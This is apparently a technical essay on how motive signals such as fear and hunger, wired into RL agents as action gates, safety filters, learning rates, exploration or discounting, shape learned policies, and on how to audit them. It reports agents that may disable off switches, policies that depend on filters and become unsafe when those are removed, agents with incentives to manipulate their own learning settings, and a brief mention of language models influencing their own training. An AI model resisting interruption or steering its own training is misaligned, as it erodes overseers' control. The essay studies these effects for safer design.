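There is less experimental evidence than theory. Leike and colleagues, citing Orseau and Armstrong, state that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible, although a simple modification can sometimes make them so. They trained A2C, a policy-gradient agent, on their tests. It learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden safety scores in the group of tests that includes Off-Switch. This is only weak evidence that A2C disables its off switch, because the same summary covers four other tests and an off-policy agent. Çağatan and Zhao trained small language models by reinforcement learning on four tests from the same collection, but not on Off-Switch.

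In the only policy-gradient experiment by Langlois and Everitt, the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, behaved unlike the four other algorithms they tested. Three buttons give 1, 0 and −1 points, and a gate makes the agent most likely to press whichever button its policy prefers least. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always proposed the best button and averaged −0.46 points. UH-CMA-ES mostly proposed the worst button, so the agent tended to press the best one, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its proposals almost evenly between the two better buttons and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave the explanation to future work. No designer would build a fear gate that inverts the robot's preferences, so this result is a poor guide to how REINFORCE would respond to a more ordinary gate.

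On-policy policy-gradient methods probably belong with the algorithms that adapt, because their updates use returns that the gate has already affected. The same reasoning applies to some versions of Q-learning. Leike and colleagues restricted their off-policy agent, Rainbow, to updates that look one step ahead. When they allowed updates that summed three steps of actual reward before using its estimates, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

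## What policies learn when a gate is present during training

The closest counterparts to a fear gate that researchers have studied experimentally are action masks in game-playing agents and safety filters in robots. In both, code outside the network blocks certain actions. Two research groups have tested what happens when that code is removed.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) call a gate that blocks actions (a mask) a *pre-shield* and a gate that replaces them a *post-shield*. Both act on actions whose risk exceeds a set limit. If every action exceeds the limit, their pre-shield allows the least risky ones. The designer of a post-shield has to choose the replacement action, such as braking. A safety filter resembles a post-shield, but it usually changes the proposed action only as much as needed to keep the robot safe.

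### Removing a mask after training

In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game. At each step, the agent picks a square on the map and gives an order to the unit there. Usually only two squares hold a unit that the agent can command, out of 16 on the smallest map and 576 on the largest. A mask blocked the other squares. It also blocked invalid attack targets, but it didn't check the rest of the order, so the agent could still waste a turn on an impossible direction.

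They compared four regimes. The first kept the mask throughout, and the second removed it for testing. The third never used a mask and subtracted a penalty for each invalid action. The fourth, "naive" masking, chose actions with the mask but calculated the updates as if there were none. The table gives average returns over four training runs:

| Map | Mask kept | Mask removed after training | No mask, best of four penalties | Naive mask |
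|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 40 | 59.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 1 | 40 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 0.5 | 38.5 |

The losses in the second regime follow from how a mask affects the updates. The mask replaces a blocked action's score with a huge negative number before the scores become probabilities, so the update has no direct effect on the network's own score for that action. Suppose four actions have equal scores, the third is blocked, and the agent picks the first and gets a reward of 1. In units of the learning rate, the update raises the first score by 0.67, lowers the other two allowed scores by 0.33 each, and leaves the blocked score unchanged. Without the mask, the first score would rise by 0.75 and the other three would each fall by 0.25.

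The network learns which allowed action is good but gets no direct evidence that blocked ones are bad. Suppose the right square has a score of 5 and every blocked square stays at 0. Once the mask is gone, the agent picks the right square 91% of the time if there are 14 blocked squares, but only 21% of the time if there are 574. Real networks share weights between squares, so the blocked scores will drift, but the growing number of blocked squares explains why removing the mask did more damage on larger maps.

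The agents had still learned something useful. On the largest map, they picked a square without a usable unit about 151 times in a 200-step episode, so roughly a quarter of their choices were valid, whereas random picks would be valid 0.35% of the time.

A fear gate could leave a worse gap than this mask did. The blocked squares in the game were useless almost everywhere, and choosing one only wasted a turn. Near the ditch, the gate blocks "forward", which is usually the best action in the rest of the orchard. The network's score for "forward" near the ditch depends mostly on what the network learned elsewhere, so if an engineer deletes the gate, the robot may drive straight into the ditch.

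### Training without the mask

The agents without a mask almost never scored on the three larger maps. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) identify a cause in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. When an action is useless in the places an agent has visited, training lowers the score the policy gives that action there. Because different situations share weights, the action's score also falls in places the agent has not reached, including the one place where the action is needed.

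Suppose the orchard robot starts every run among the trees and has a "plug in" action that works only when the robot is at the charger. It tries "plug in" among the trees, gains nothing, and becomes less likely to try it anywhere. By the time it first reaches the charger, it rarely tries the action. A mask that blocks the action among the trees prevents this, because the useless attempts never happen.

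Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound on the action's probability at the first place where it is valid:

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

Here s* is that place, n is the number of actions, and K is the sum of how strongly each update so far has carried over to s*. If 50 updates each contribute 0.1, K is 5, and with 11 actions the bound falls from 9% to 0.06%. The proof assumes that the action is worse than some valid alternative everywhere the agent has been, and that the network's internal features at s* overlap with those of the visited places. It also treats these features as fixed, although they change as a real network learns.

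In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of descending a staircase when standing on one began at about 2.3%. Without a mask, it fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed under 1% for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed between about 50% and 100%. But the agents without a mask recovered. With the strongest of three network designs, they reached a final return of 43.9, against 45.6 with the mask, and in a simpler version of the game they scored slightly higher than the masked agents. Suppression seems mainly to slow training, so a short training run can end before the agents recover. Huang and Ontañón's agents trained for only 500,000 steps, which may be why they never recovered.

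Zabounidis and colleagues also report that agents trained only with a mask collapsed to a return of −0.9 in Craftax when a classifier's predicted mask replaced the true one. These agents had received no training in predicting masks. Huang and Ontañón found only partial losses, but their test was different. A bad mask can block the right action, so it may do more harm than no mask at all.

To remedy this, they trained the network to predict the mask alongside its main task. The best version scored 43.2 with its own predicted masks and 48.8 with the true ones. A designer could do the same with a fear gate by training the robot's network to predict when the gate will act. The weights would then contain a copy of the gate's rule, which could replace the gate if the ditch sensor were missing. If someone later changed the formula for fear, the copy would still follow the old rule.

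### Recording the proposed or the executed action

The choice of which action to record determined what Q-learning learned at the fork, and it also affects what a network learns behind a safety filter. Suppose a fear filter limits the robot to 1 metre per second beside the ditch, and the network proposes 3. Storing the proposed speed teaches the network that proposing 3 there is harmless, while storing the executed speed gives it no evidence about 3.

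On-policy methods must store the proposed action, according to *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024). These methods adjust the probability of the action that the policy produced, and a network that always proposes about 3 may have had almost no chance of proposing 1. Off-policy methods can store either action. If they store the executed one, the network can learn from the filter's output as it would from an expert's actions.

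Naive masking sampled actions from the masked probabilities, while it computed updates from the unmasked ones. With this mismatch, the policy changed far more from one update to the next than in the other regimes, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to reach the target return, compared with 18% for ordinary masking. However, the updates also lowered the scores of blocked actions, which ordinary masking does not change. A policy trained this way might therefore cope better once the mask is removed, but Huang and Ontañón tested removal only after ordinary masking.

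Even with correct records, training may not favour a safe proposal over an unsafe one. At the ditch, proposals of 1, 2 and 3 all lead to the same executed speed and so to the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing". It occurs whether the code treats the filter as part of the environment, where the rewards are identical, or as part of the policy, where the gradient loses the component that would move the proposal back towards the limit. Nothing then determines how far above the limit the proposals end up, and this becomes visible only when someone removes the filter.

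### Penalising the network for triggering the gate

A common fix subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction:

r = task reward − α × (proposed action − executed action)²

The penalty now subtracts 0, α and 4α from the reward for proposals of 1, 2 and 3, so training encourages the network to propose a safe speed itself. It also means that fear now affects the reward as well as the gate.

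Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. They trained it with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, five times per setting. A perfect flight earns 250 points, but the filter kept the drone inside an area 5% smaller than the figure. The drones that trained with the filter also started each episode from a safe state. All of these returns leave out the penalties:

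| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Under a weak penalty, the drones flew well with the filter but could barely do the task without it. At α = 10, the average return was the same with or without the filter, although returns without it varied a good deal between runs. A drone that had never trained with the filter lost about 22 points when the researchers added it.

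In the first two rows, with the filter off, drones that trained behind it score 11, compared with 222 for drones that trained without it. This meets the definition of absorption, since training with the filter produced weights that behave differently even after it is removed. The drones absorbed an inability to fly without the filter, which is the opposite of the caution a designer might expect it to teach.

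The stronger penalties restored the ability to fly, but without the filter, the drones in every setting still broke the safety limits. They did so less often as α rose. A drone can therefore keep its full return after losing its filter and still be unsafe, so an engineer needs to measure both return and safety violations.

A small calculation shows why a penalty leaves some violations behind and why a very strong one costs performance. Suppose the robot's reward is its executed speed, the limit is 1, and exploration randomly adds or subtracts 0.5 from the speed the network aims for. The best speed to aim for depends on the penalty:

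| α | Best speed to aim for | Average executed speed | Top speed if the filter is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.05 |

The last column assumes that the robot keeps exploring after the filter is removed. At α = 10, the network targets a speed well below the limit because even an occasional correction carries such a large penalty, but its fastest proposals still go slightly over the limit. If the network could also learn to explore less, it could target a speed closer to the limit.

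The penalty also gives the robot one more reason to avoid the ditch altogether.

### When a filtered policy is optimal

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can get as much reward as the best safe policy even with no information about the filter and no penalty for triggering it. This seems hard to reconcile with dependence on a filter.

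The two results are compatible. The policy in the theorem has no model of the filter, but it trains and runs behind the same one. The theorem defines optimality by the filter's output. At the ditch, a network that always proposes 3 metres per second is as good by this standard as one that proposes 1, because the robot drives at 1 either way. The theorem therefore holds even if the network depends completely on the filter, and it guarantees nothing about the network alone.

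The filter replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so the actions a network can bring about are exactly the safe ones. The best result with the filter therefore equals the best result among safe policies. The environment and the filter together form an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so an algorithm that converges on such problems also converges on this one, under its usual conditions.

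Apart from some technical conditions, the proof needs the following:

- The filter never lets through an action that could lead to failure, now or later.
- It never changes an action that is safe.
- Every training episode starts in a situation from which the robot can stay safe.
- The filter, the environment and the reward rule stay the same over time, and rewards are bounded.

A typical hunger gate fails the first two conditions. Suppose driving uses 1% of the battery per 10 metres, and the gate sends the robot to its charger when 20% is left. At 300 metres from the charger, the robot needs 30% to get back, so the gate acts too late. At 50 metres it needs only 5%, so the gate interrupts the harvest too early. A perfect gate would compare the remaining charge with the distance. Pranger and Könighofer's shields calculate the risk of each action from a model of the environment, but a shield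 with a 5% risk limit would also fail the first condition.

These two faults affect training differently. If the gate acts too early, part of the proof still shows that the best policy behind a fixed gate is the best one that uses only the actions the gate allows. The robot misses some apples, and training cannot recover them. If the gate acts too late, the robot sometimes gets stranded during training and loses reward. That loss gives a network that receives its charge and distance as inputs an incentive to turn back earlier on its own. The network can therefore learn more caution with a gate that sometimes fails during training than with a perfect one, though the failures reduce reward during training.

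Oh and colleagues tested a valid filter and an approximate one on a simulated car. One task was to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and the other was to follow a circle as fast as possible while staying inside a square. The valid filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a stop. With this filter, there were no violations in any of the five training runs per task. The approximate filter relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two methods that trained without a filter. Both filters led to final returns at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods, though on the circle task returns were clearly lower with the approximate filter than with the valid one. An imperfect gate can therefore work well without guaranteeing safety. *FAITH*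 (2026), which also uses a learned filter, states that its safety result for an ideal filter does not guarantee the safety of the deployed robot.

A gate that changes over time violates the last condition, and the policy's dependence on the gate can then become dangerous. Suppose the network has learned to propose 3 metres per second beside the ditch because the filter always cut this to 1. The designer then raises the limit to 2, perhaps because the robot has had no accidents. The robot immediately drives at 2, a speed it has never tried there. Its good record came from the filter's lower limit, so it was not evidence that the limit could safely be raised.

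Some gates are designed to change. The fear threshold in Hu and colleagues' self-driving car depends on how familiar the situation is, so it presumably changes as the car gains experience. The theorem's condition can still hold if the variables behind such a change are part of the state and follow fixed rules. But a network that does not receive those variables as inputs may be unable to find the best policy, because the gate will sometimes allow and sometimes block the same proposal when the network's inputs are the same.

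### Adding the filter only after training

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters that a policy trains behind its filter. Two four-legged robots face each other on a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The method has two stages. In the first, a robot learns to stay safe against an opponent trained to make it fail. This produces a fallback policy and a network that scores how safe an action is, which together form the filter. In the second, the robots learn to win while the filter corrects their proposed actions. The filter searches for a nearby action that the network scores as safe enough, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. The policies trained in this stage receive no description of the filter and no penalty for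 triggering it. The robots play about a third of their practice games against earlier versions of the policies, which keeps them from adapting to a single opponent.

The comparison methods discouraged violations during training in other ways, such as ending the episode or subtracting a penalty. Wu and colleagues tested each method as trained and then with the same filter added. They did this in the game above and in a second one with an attacker and a defender. Arrows show the change, in per cent, when they added the filter:

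| Method | Wins | Games without a violation | Wins, attack and defence | Games without a violation, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter throughout | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Episode ends on violation | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
| Limit on violations, adaptive penalty | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |
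| Limit on violations, constrained updates | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |

Adding the filter after training usually made the robots safer, but it did little to improve their win rates in the first game and lowered three of the four win rates in the second. Wu and colleagues attribute this to policies that keep proposing unsafe moves, which the filter then interrupts. They write that a policy trained with the filter learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections.

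The win rates suggest that training with the filter helps, which is consistent with the drone losing points when it first flew with one. The explanation has less support, because the study doesn't report how often the filter intervened for each method. About one game in ten ended in a violation even with the filter in place throughout, so the filter was not perfect, as the study's theory assumes. The study proves that, with perfect filters, policies in equilibrium leave no weakness for a safe opponent to exploit, but it leaves the effect of filter errors as an open question.

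On real robots against a human opponent, the filtered policy succeeded in 7 of 10 attacks and 7 of 10 defences. The best comparison method succeeded in 5 and 6, but the researchers ran the comparison robots without the filter, so we can't tell from these trials how much of the advantage came from training with the filter and how much from having it on during the trials. Wu and colleagues also don't report testing their own policies with the filter switched off. Their robots may have learned to avoid danger themselves, or they may depend on the filter as heavily as the drones with weak penalties did.

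## A motive that sets learning rate or exploration

Training cannot disconnect a motive that sets the learning rate, because the code multiplies every update by that rate regardless of what the network has learned. The motive's effect on the finished robot's behaviour can still fade, or it can remain long after an engineer deletes the variable, depending on which setting the motive controls and when the code computes it.

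### Doya's proposal

Most agents of this kind go back to the neuroscientist Kenji Doya. In 2002 he proposed that four chemicals that act broadly across the brain correspond to four quantities in reinforcement learning:

| Brain chemical | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Dopamine | Temporal-difference error δ |
| Serotonin | Discount factor γ |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature 1/τ |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate α |

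The motivation, according to a project page at ATR, a Japanese research institute, was that most learning robots worked only in laboratories, while even very primitive animals adjust to unexpected surroundings without a supervisor. The brain therefore presumably has some way to tune its own learning.

The evidence since then is mixed. According to OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, an online textbook chapter, serotonin neurons in rats fire more while they wait for food or water, and several laboratories found that activating such neurons promotes waiting for delayed rewards. But other experiments link the same neurons to switching choices when the rewards change, and a 2021 model connects serotonin to the learning rate instead. The table is still a useful source of designs, though its account of the brain isn't settled.

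Robot builders attached emotions to the same settings. Moerland and colleagues describe an agent built by Shi and co-authors in which joy affects the temporal-difference error, anger the temperature, fear the learning rate, and relief the discount factor, which sets how far ahead the agent looks. Von Haugwitz instead used fear for the discount factor and surprise for the learning rate.

Surprise slows learning in von Haugwitz's agent, whereas stress speeds it up in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, where it can raise the learning rate up to a fixed ceiling. The EILS proposal presents the expected gains as a hypothesis.

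### When the learning rate leaves no trace

Take a learner that stores a separate estimate V for each situation in a table. After each outcome it adds αδ to V, where δ is the outcome minus V. When V equals the true average, the good and bad errors cancel. If hunger fixes α before the outcome arrives, they still cancel:

E[αδ] = α E[δ] = 0

Here E[…] stands for the average. A hungry robot moves towards the true value in bigger steps, but it ends up in the same place. The same holds for Q-learning with a table, as long as the robot keeps trying every action in every situation and its learning rates add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The infinite sum lets the robot correct any early mistake, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die out. Multiplying the rates by 1 + h, which lies between 1 and 2, preserves both conditions on the rates. If a fear variable set the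 rate to zero near the ditch, the rates there would no longer add up to infinity, and the robot's estimates there would never change.

Many designers keep the rate constant instead, so the motive retains some influence. As OIST notes, a learner with rate α averages over roughly the last 1/α outcomes, which is about ten at α = 0.1 and five at α = 0.2. If training stops while the robot is hungry, its final estimates depend more on its last few trips.

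*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) compared simulated navigating agents with and without a motivational signal, using the same random seed. By episode 100, the agents with the signal were heading for the target area while the others still wandered, but by episode 1,200 both kinds drove straight to the goal without collisions. These are example trajectories on one task, so the two kinds of agent could still differ in other runs or on other tasks.

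The cancellation depends on when the code reads h, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose an old charger works half the time, and the hungry robot gets a reward of 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't. A successful charge reduces h from 1 to 0, and a failed one leaves it at 1. If the code calculates α = α₀(1 + h) using the value of h before the attempt, the learning rate is 2α₀ either way, and the estimate settles around the correct value of 0.5. If it uses the same formula with the value of h after the attempt, the rate is α₀ after a success and 2α₀ after a failure, and the estimate settles around 0.33.

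### Learning more from bad outcomes

Some designers make the rate depend on the outcome deliberately, for example so that a fearful robot learns more from its accidents. Suppose an action yields +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the learning rate is 0.1 after a good outcome and 0.2 after a bad one. The estimate V stops drifting when the average upward push equals the average downward push:

0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.2 × (V + 1)

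This gives V = −1/3, although the true average is 0. More experience doesn't correct the error. With constant rates, the estimate keeps moving around −1/3, typically by about 0.25. If both rates shrink over time at a fixed ratio of 2 to 1, the estimate converges to −1/3.

*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) proves this convergence for any bounded reward whose draws are independent and follow the same distribution. The limit is an *expectile*, a kind of lopsided average. With a ratio of 2 to 1, the average excess above the expectile is twice the average shortfall below it. In the example, the excess is 0.5 × 1.33 = 0.67 and the shortfall is 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33. The same quantity appears in an economic theory of people who give extra weight to disappointment.

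The error matters when the robot has to choose. Suppose a second action always yields −0.1, so its prediction errors shrink to zero and the robot estimates its value correctly. The robot compares −0.1 with −0.33 and picks the safe action, which earns 0.1 less on average than the risky one. Training has absorbed this caution, so deleting the fear variable from the finished robot doesn't remove the caution. Even if the robot keeps learning with equal rates, it can correct its estimate only by trying the risky action again, which it now rarely does.

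Other researchers want this caution. In Mihatsch and Neuneier's 2002 rule, the learner multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, with κ between −1 and 1. At κ = 1/3, negative errors get twice the weight of positive ones. In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013) treat this rule as one of a larger family and prove that Q-learning with these rules converges. They also define a *subjective probability*, the probability of the better outcome that would make the learner's estimate correct. For the gamble between +1 and −1, the learner's estimate is −1/3, so the subjective probability is (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3 instead of the true 1/2.

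Shen and colleagues found that a rule from this family described people's choices in an investment task significantly better than ordinary Q-learning. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the version with two learning rates to model how people differ in sensitivity to losses. If a designer raises a robot's learning rate after accidents just to speed up learning, the robot will therefore also become more risk-averse, unless the outcomes are fully predictable.

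### The same motive in a neural network

In a network, doubling the learning rate for one experience has roughly the same effect as including it in the training data twice. This gives another way to calculate the −0.33. If bad outcomes count twice, they make up two thirds of the data, and the ordinary average is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. Bellini and colleagues show that every expectile is an ordinary average after this kind of reweighting, where the disappointing outcomes are those below the expectile. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a related rule as minimizing a lopsided error instead of the usual squared error.

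Reweighting can also bias a network when the learning rate depends only on the situation, although this is harmless in a table. Suppose picking yields 10 apples on a full battery and none on an empty one, the robot meets both cases equally often, and the network cannot tell them apart. The network then learns one estimate for both cases, which is 5 if the rates are equal. With α = α₀(1 + h), the empty-battery cases count twice, and the estimate falls to (10 + 0 + 0)/3 ≈ 3.3.

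A network that receives the battery level as input and is large enough to fit both cases can learn 10 and 0 exactly. Once it has, the errors are zero, so how heavily they are weighted no longer matters. A hunger-dependent learning rate therefore affects what the network ends up learning mainly when the network has to compromise between situations or training stops before it has fitted them all.

The optimizer can also weaken the motive's effect. Many networks train with Adam, an update rule that divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If hunger doubles the gradients for long enough, the divisor doubles too and the step returns to its usual size. The designer can prevent this by multiplying the step by the hunger signal after the division.

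### Exploration changes the action and the data

When hunger h raises the temperature τ, an engineer can observe its effect on the current action by changing h in a trained robot. But the experience the robot gathered while hungry also shaped its weights, and changing h after training cannot undo that.

For example, suppose a near row of trees yields 5 apples a trip and a far row yields 8. The robot has tried only the near row, so it estimates 5 for that row and 0 for the far one. At τ = 1, it tries the far row on 0.7% of trips and has about a 51% chance of not trying it at all in 100 trips. At τ = 5, it tries the far row on 27% of trips and will almost certainly try it within 20. If training ends after 100 trips, hunger may have determined which row the robot visits from then on. Raising τ after training, in a robot that never tried the far row, will make its driving more random, but its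 estimates will still be 5 and 0.

With unlimited training, a table-based Q-learner that never stops exploring learns the correct value of both rows at either temperature. The effect on the data is therefore strongest when training is short or exploration ends early. The survey *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025) describes path-planning work in which regret sets how quickly the share of random actions declines. Once that share reaches zero, regret can affect the agent only through what the agent has already learned.

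### How a network can swamp a temperature

The temperature divides the scores that the policy gives to the actions, so its effect depends on how far apart the scores are. The table gives the probability of the preferred action when there are two:

| Gap between the scores | τ = 1 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 20 | more than 0.99 | 0.98 |

A rise in hunger that takes τ from 1 to 5 changes the robot's behaviour a great deal when the gap is 2, but an observer would hardly notice the change when the gap is 20. The motive is bypassed in the second case, even though the code still computes hunger and changes the temperature.

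Policy-gradient training can produce such gaps without specific pressure against hunger, because it keeps raising the score of an action that reliably earns more. A network that receives h as an input can cancel the motive's effect more precisely by multiplying its scores by 5 whenever τ is 5.

In Q-learning, the scores are estimates of the return, so training can't inflate them freely, but the designer can do so by accident. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but turns a gap of 2 between two scores into a gap of 20.

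One remedy is to raise the temperature as the action values spread out. *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2003), by Schweighofer and Doya, mentions a method by Ishii and co-authors that does this by lowering the inverse temperature as the variance of those values rises.

Another method is an *entropy bonus*, a term in the training objective that rewards the policy for spreading its choices. If the bonus has weight τ and one of two actions earns 1 more than the other, the best gap between their logits for a single choice is 1/τ, so at τ = 0.5 the gap settles at 2. *EILS* uses this method and raises the weight when its curiosity variable falls below a set level. The bonus affects behavior by changing the policy's parameters during training, so once training ends, the current level of curiosity no longer affects how randomly the agent acts.

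A fixed share of random actions is more robust. With two actions, if the code replaces the network's choice with a random one 20% of the time, the robot takes its preferred action 90% of the time whether the gap is 2 or 2,000. This code runs after the network, so it works like an action gate, and training can respond to it as it does to other gates. If random moves are dangerous beside the ditch, some algorithms will learn to stay away from it, much as they learned to walk around the whisky.

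### A motive that sets the discount factor

The discount factor, γ, differs from the other settings because it helps define what the agent is trying to maximize. Moerland and colleagues list it as part of the task, alongside the rewards and the rules of the environment. Agents with different learning rates can converge on the same best policy, but changing the discount factor may change which policy is best, and more training won't remove that difference.

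Suppose the robot can pick 1 apple immediately or drive for ten steps and pick 4. At γ = 0.9, the four apples are worth 4 × 0.9¹⁰ = 1.39, so it drives. At γ = 0.8, they are worth 0.43, so it takes the single apple. If fear lowers γ from 0.9 to 0.8 throughout training, the robot learns to favor immediate rewards, and deleting fear afterwards won't undo that.

*Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning* interprets discounting by γ as equivalent to having a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step, with no discounting. In the example, fear therefore makes the robot behave as if its risk of destruction had risen from 10% to 20% per step. That could be sensible if the ditch were really that dangerous, but otherwise the robot gives up apples for no reason.

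OIST suggests setting γ so that 1/(1 − γ) is about the number of steps to the goal. By this measure, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.8 shortens the robot's horizon from ten steps to five.

Fear usually comes and goes, so its effect depends on how long it lasts. If γ drops to 0.8 for only the first of the ten steps, the four apples are still worth 4 × 0.8 × 0.9⁹ = 1.24, and the robot drives on. If the network receives fear as an input, it can learn to be short-sighted only when fear is likely to last. Without that input, it has to learn one compromise for frightened and calm moments that otherwise look the same.

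Changing the discount factor γ can also strengthen another motive. When the reward is the fall in hunger, the lasting weight of hunger is 1 − γ, so lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 multiplies that weight by ten.

### Can an agent influence its own learning settings?

The robot's actions affect its hunger and fear, and these affect its learning settings. Training could therefore favour actions that produce convenient settings.

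If a motive sets the discount factor, ordinary training is enough to give the robot an incentive to manipulate that motive. Suppose the robot will lose 10 points in a muddy stretch five steps ahead. The loss counts as 5.9 points now at γ = 0.9, but only 3.3 at γ = 0.8. If fear lowers γ and the robot can stay frightened by driving close to the ditch, doing so raises its calculated return, although it still loses the same 10 points. If rewards lie ahead instead, the robot has an incentive to stay calm.

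If hunger instead raises the learning rate, a robot that stays hungry may learn faster, but the benefit mostly arrives too late for the updates to credit the actions that kept it hungry. A process that compares whole robots could still detect the benefit.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of process in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

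In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent should ignore the next step and defect. A basic policy-gradient learner defected almost every time.

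They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. It regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate even though γ was still 0, because selection favoured learners that happened to cooperate and so collected higher rewards. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more common.

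The outer loop didn't need a long horizon to produce cooperation, which appeared even when selection took place after every step and used only that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is more likely to be receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

A similar correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning with γ = 0 and 10% random actions kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. With so few random actions, the agent's current move usually matched its previous one, so its data contained mostly cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. This made cooperating look better than it was for a learner with γ = 0, which should ignore the next step. A motive that lowers exploration could strengthen this correlation.

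None of these agents could change its own learning rate, so applying the result to motives is an inference. Suppose a designer trains 20 orchard robots whose learning rate rises with hunger, and every week copies the weights of the robot that picked the most apples into the robots that picked the fewest. If hungrier robots learn faster, the copying could spread a habit of delaying the charger, even though no robot's own updates reinforce that habit. Schweighofer and Doya's method also has an outer loop, but it adjusts only the settings, making small random changes and keeping those that increase reward. Population-based training also copies weights, so it can select a habit directly. A model that understands its training could also act deliberately to influence it, and researchers have observed language models doing this in experiments.

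Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next learner. In the orchard, a network that left its robot hungry would pass the hunger, and the higher learning rate, to another network. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping lowered cooperation to close to its level without the outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% when ten learners went through selection after every step. Swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had produced recommenders that shifted their users' interests faster and further.

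## How to audit each route

Suppose an auditor finds the entry "fear = 0.8" in the orchard robot's log. Whatever the route, the entry proves that the fear code ran and produced that number. If the distance sensor works, it also means that the robot was 0.4 metres from the ditch.

If fear is a network input, the entry shows that the network received 0.8, but not that the number made any difference. A gate allows a firmer conclusion, because the auditor can read its rule. A gate that blocks forward motion above 0.9 did nothing at this step, while one that subtracts 0.5f from the speed took off 0.4 metres per second. (The network may have raised its proposal to make up for it.)

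If fear enters the reward with a weight of 0.1, a fear value of 0.8 reduced the robot's reward at this step by the equivalent of 0.08 of an apple, provided the robot was still training. If training had ended, the fear value had no effect on what the robot did through this route. If the learning rate is α₀(1 + f), fear made any update at this step 1.8 times as large as it would otherwise have been. If the temperature rises with fear, the robot's choice was more random even if training had ended, by an amount that depends on how far apart the network's scores were.

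### Testing an input

The swap test takes the least effort. The auditor runs it on situations saved from ordinary shifts and scores each response against the effect the designer wrote down beforehand. The score should depend on the final action, because an auditor who measures only the internal reaction could pass an agent that doesn't act on it. *Encoded but Not in Control* converted the activity at intermediate layers of robot policies into predicted movements. Asking for a different object changed these predictions, yet the arm nearly always went for the old target.

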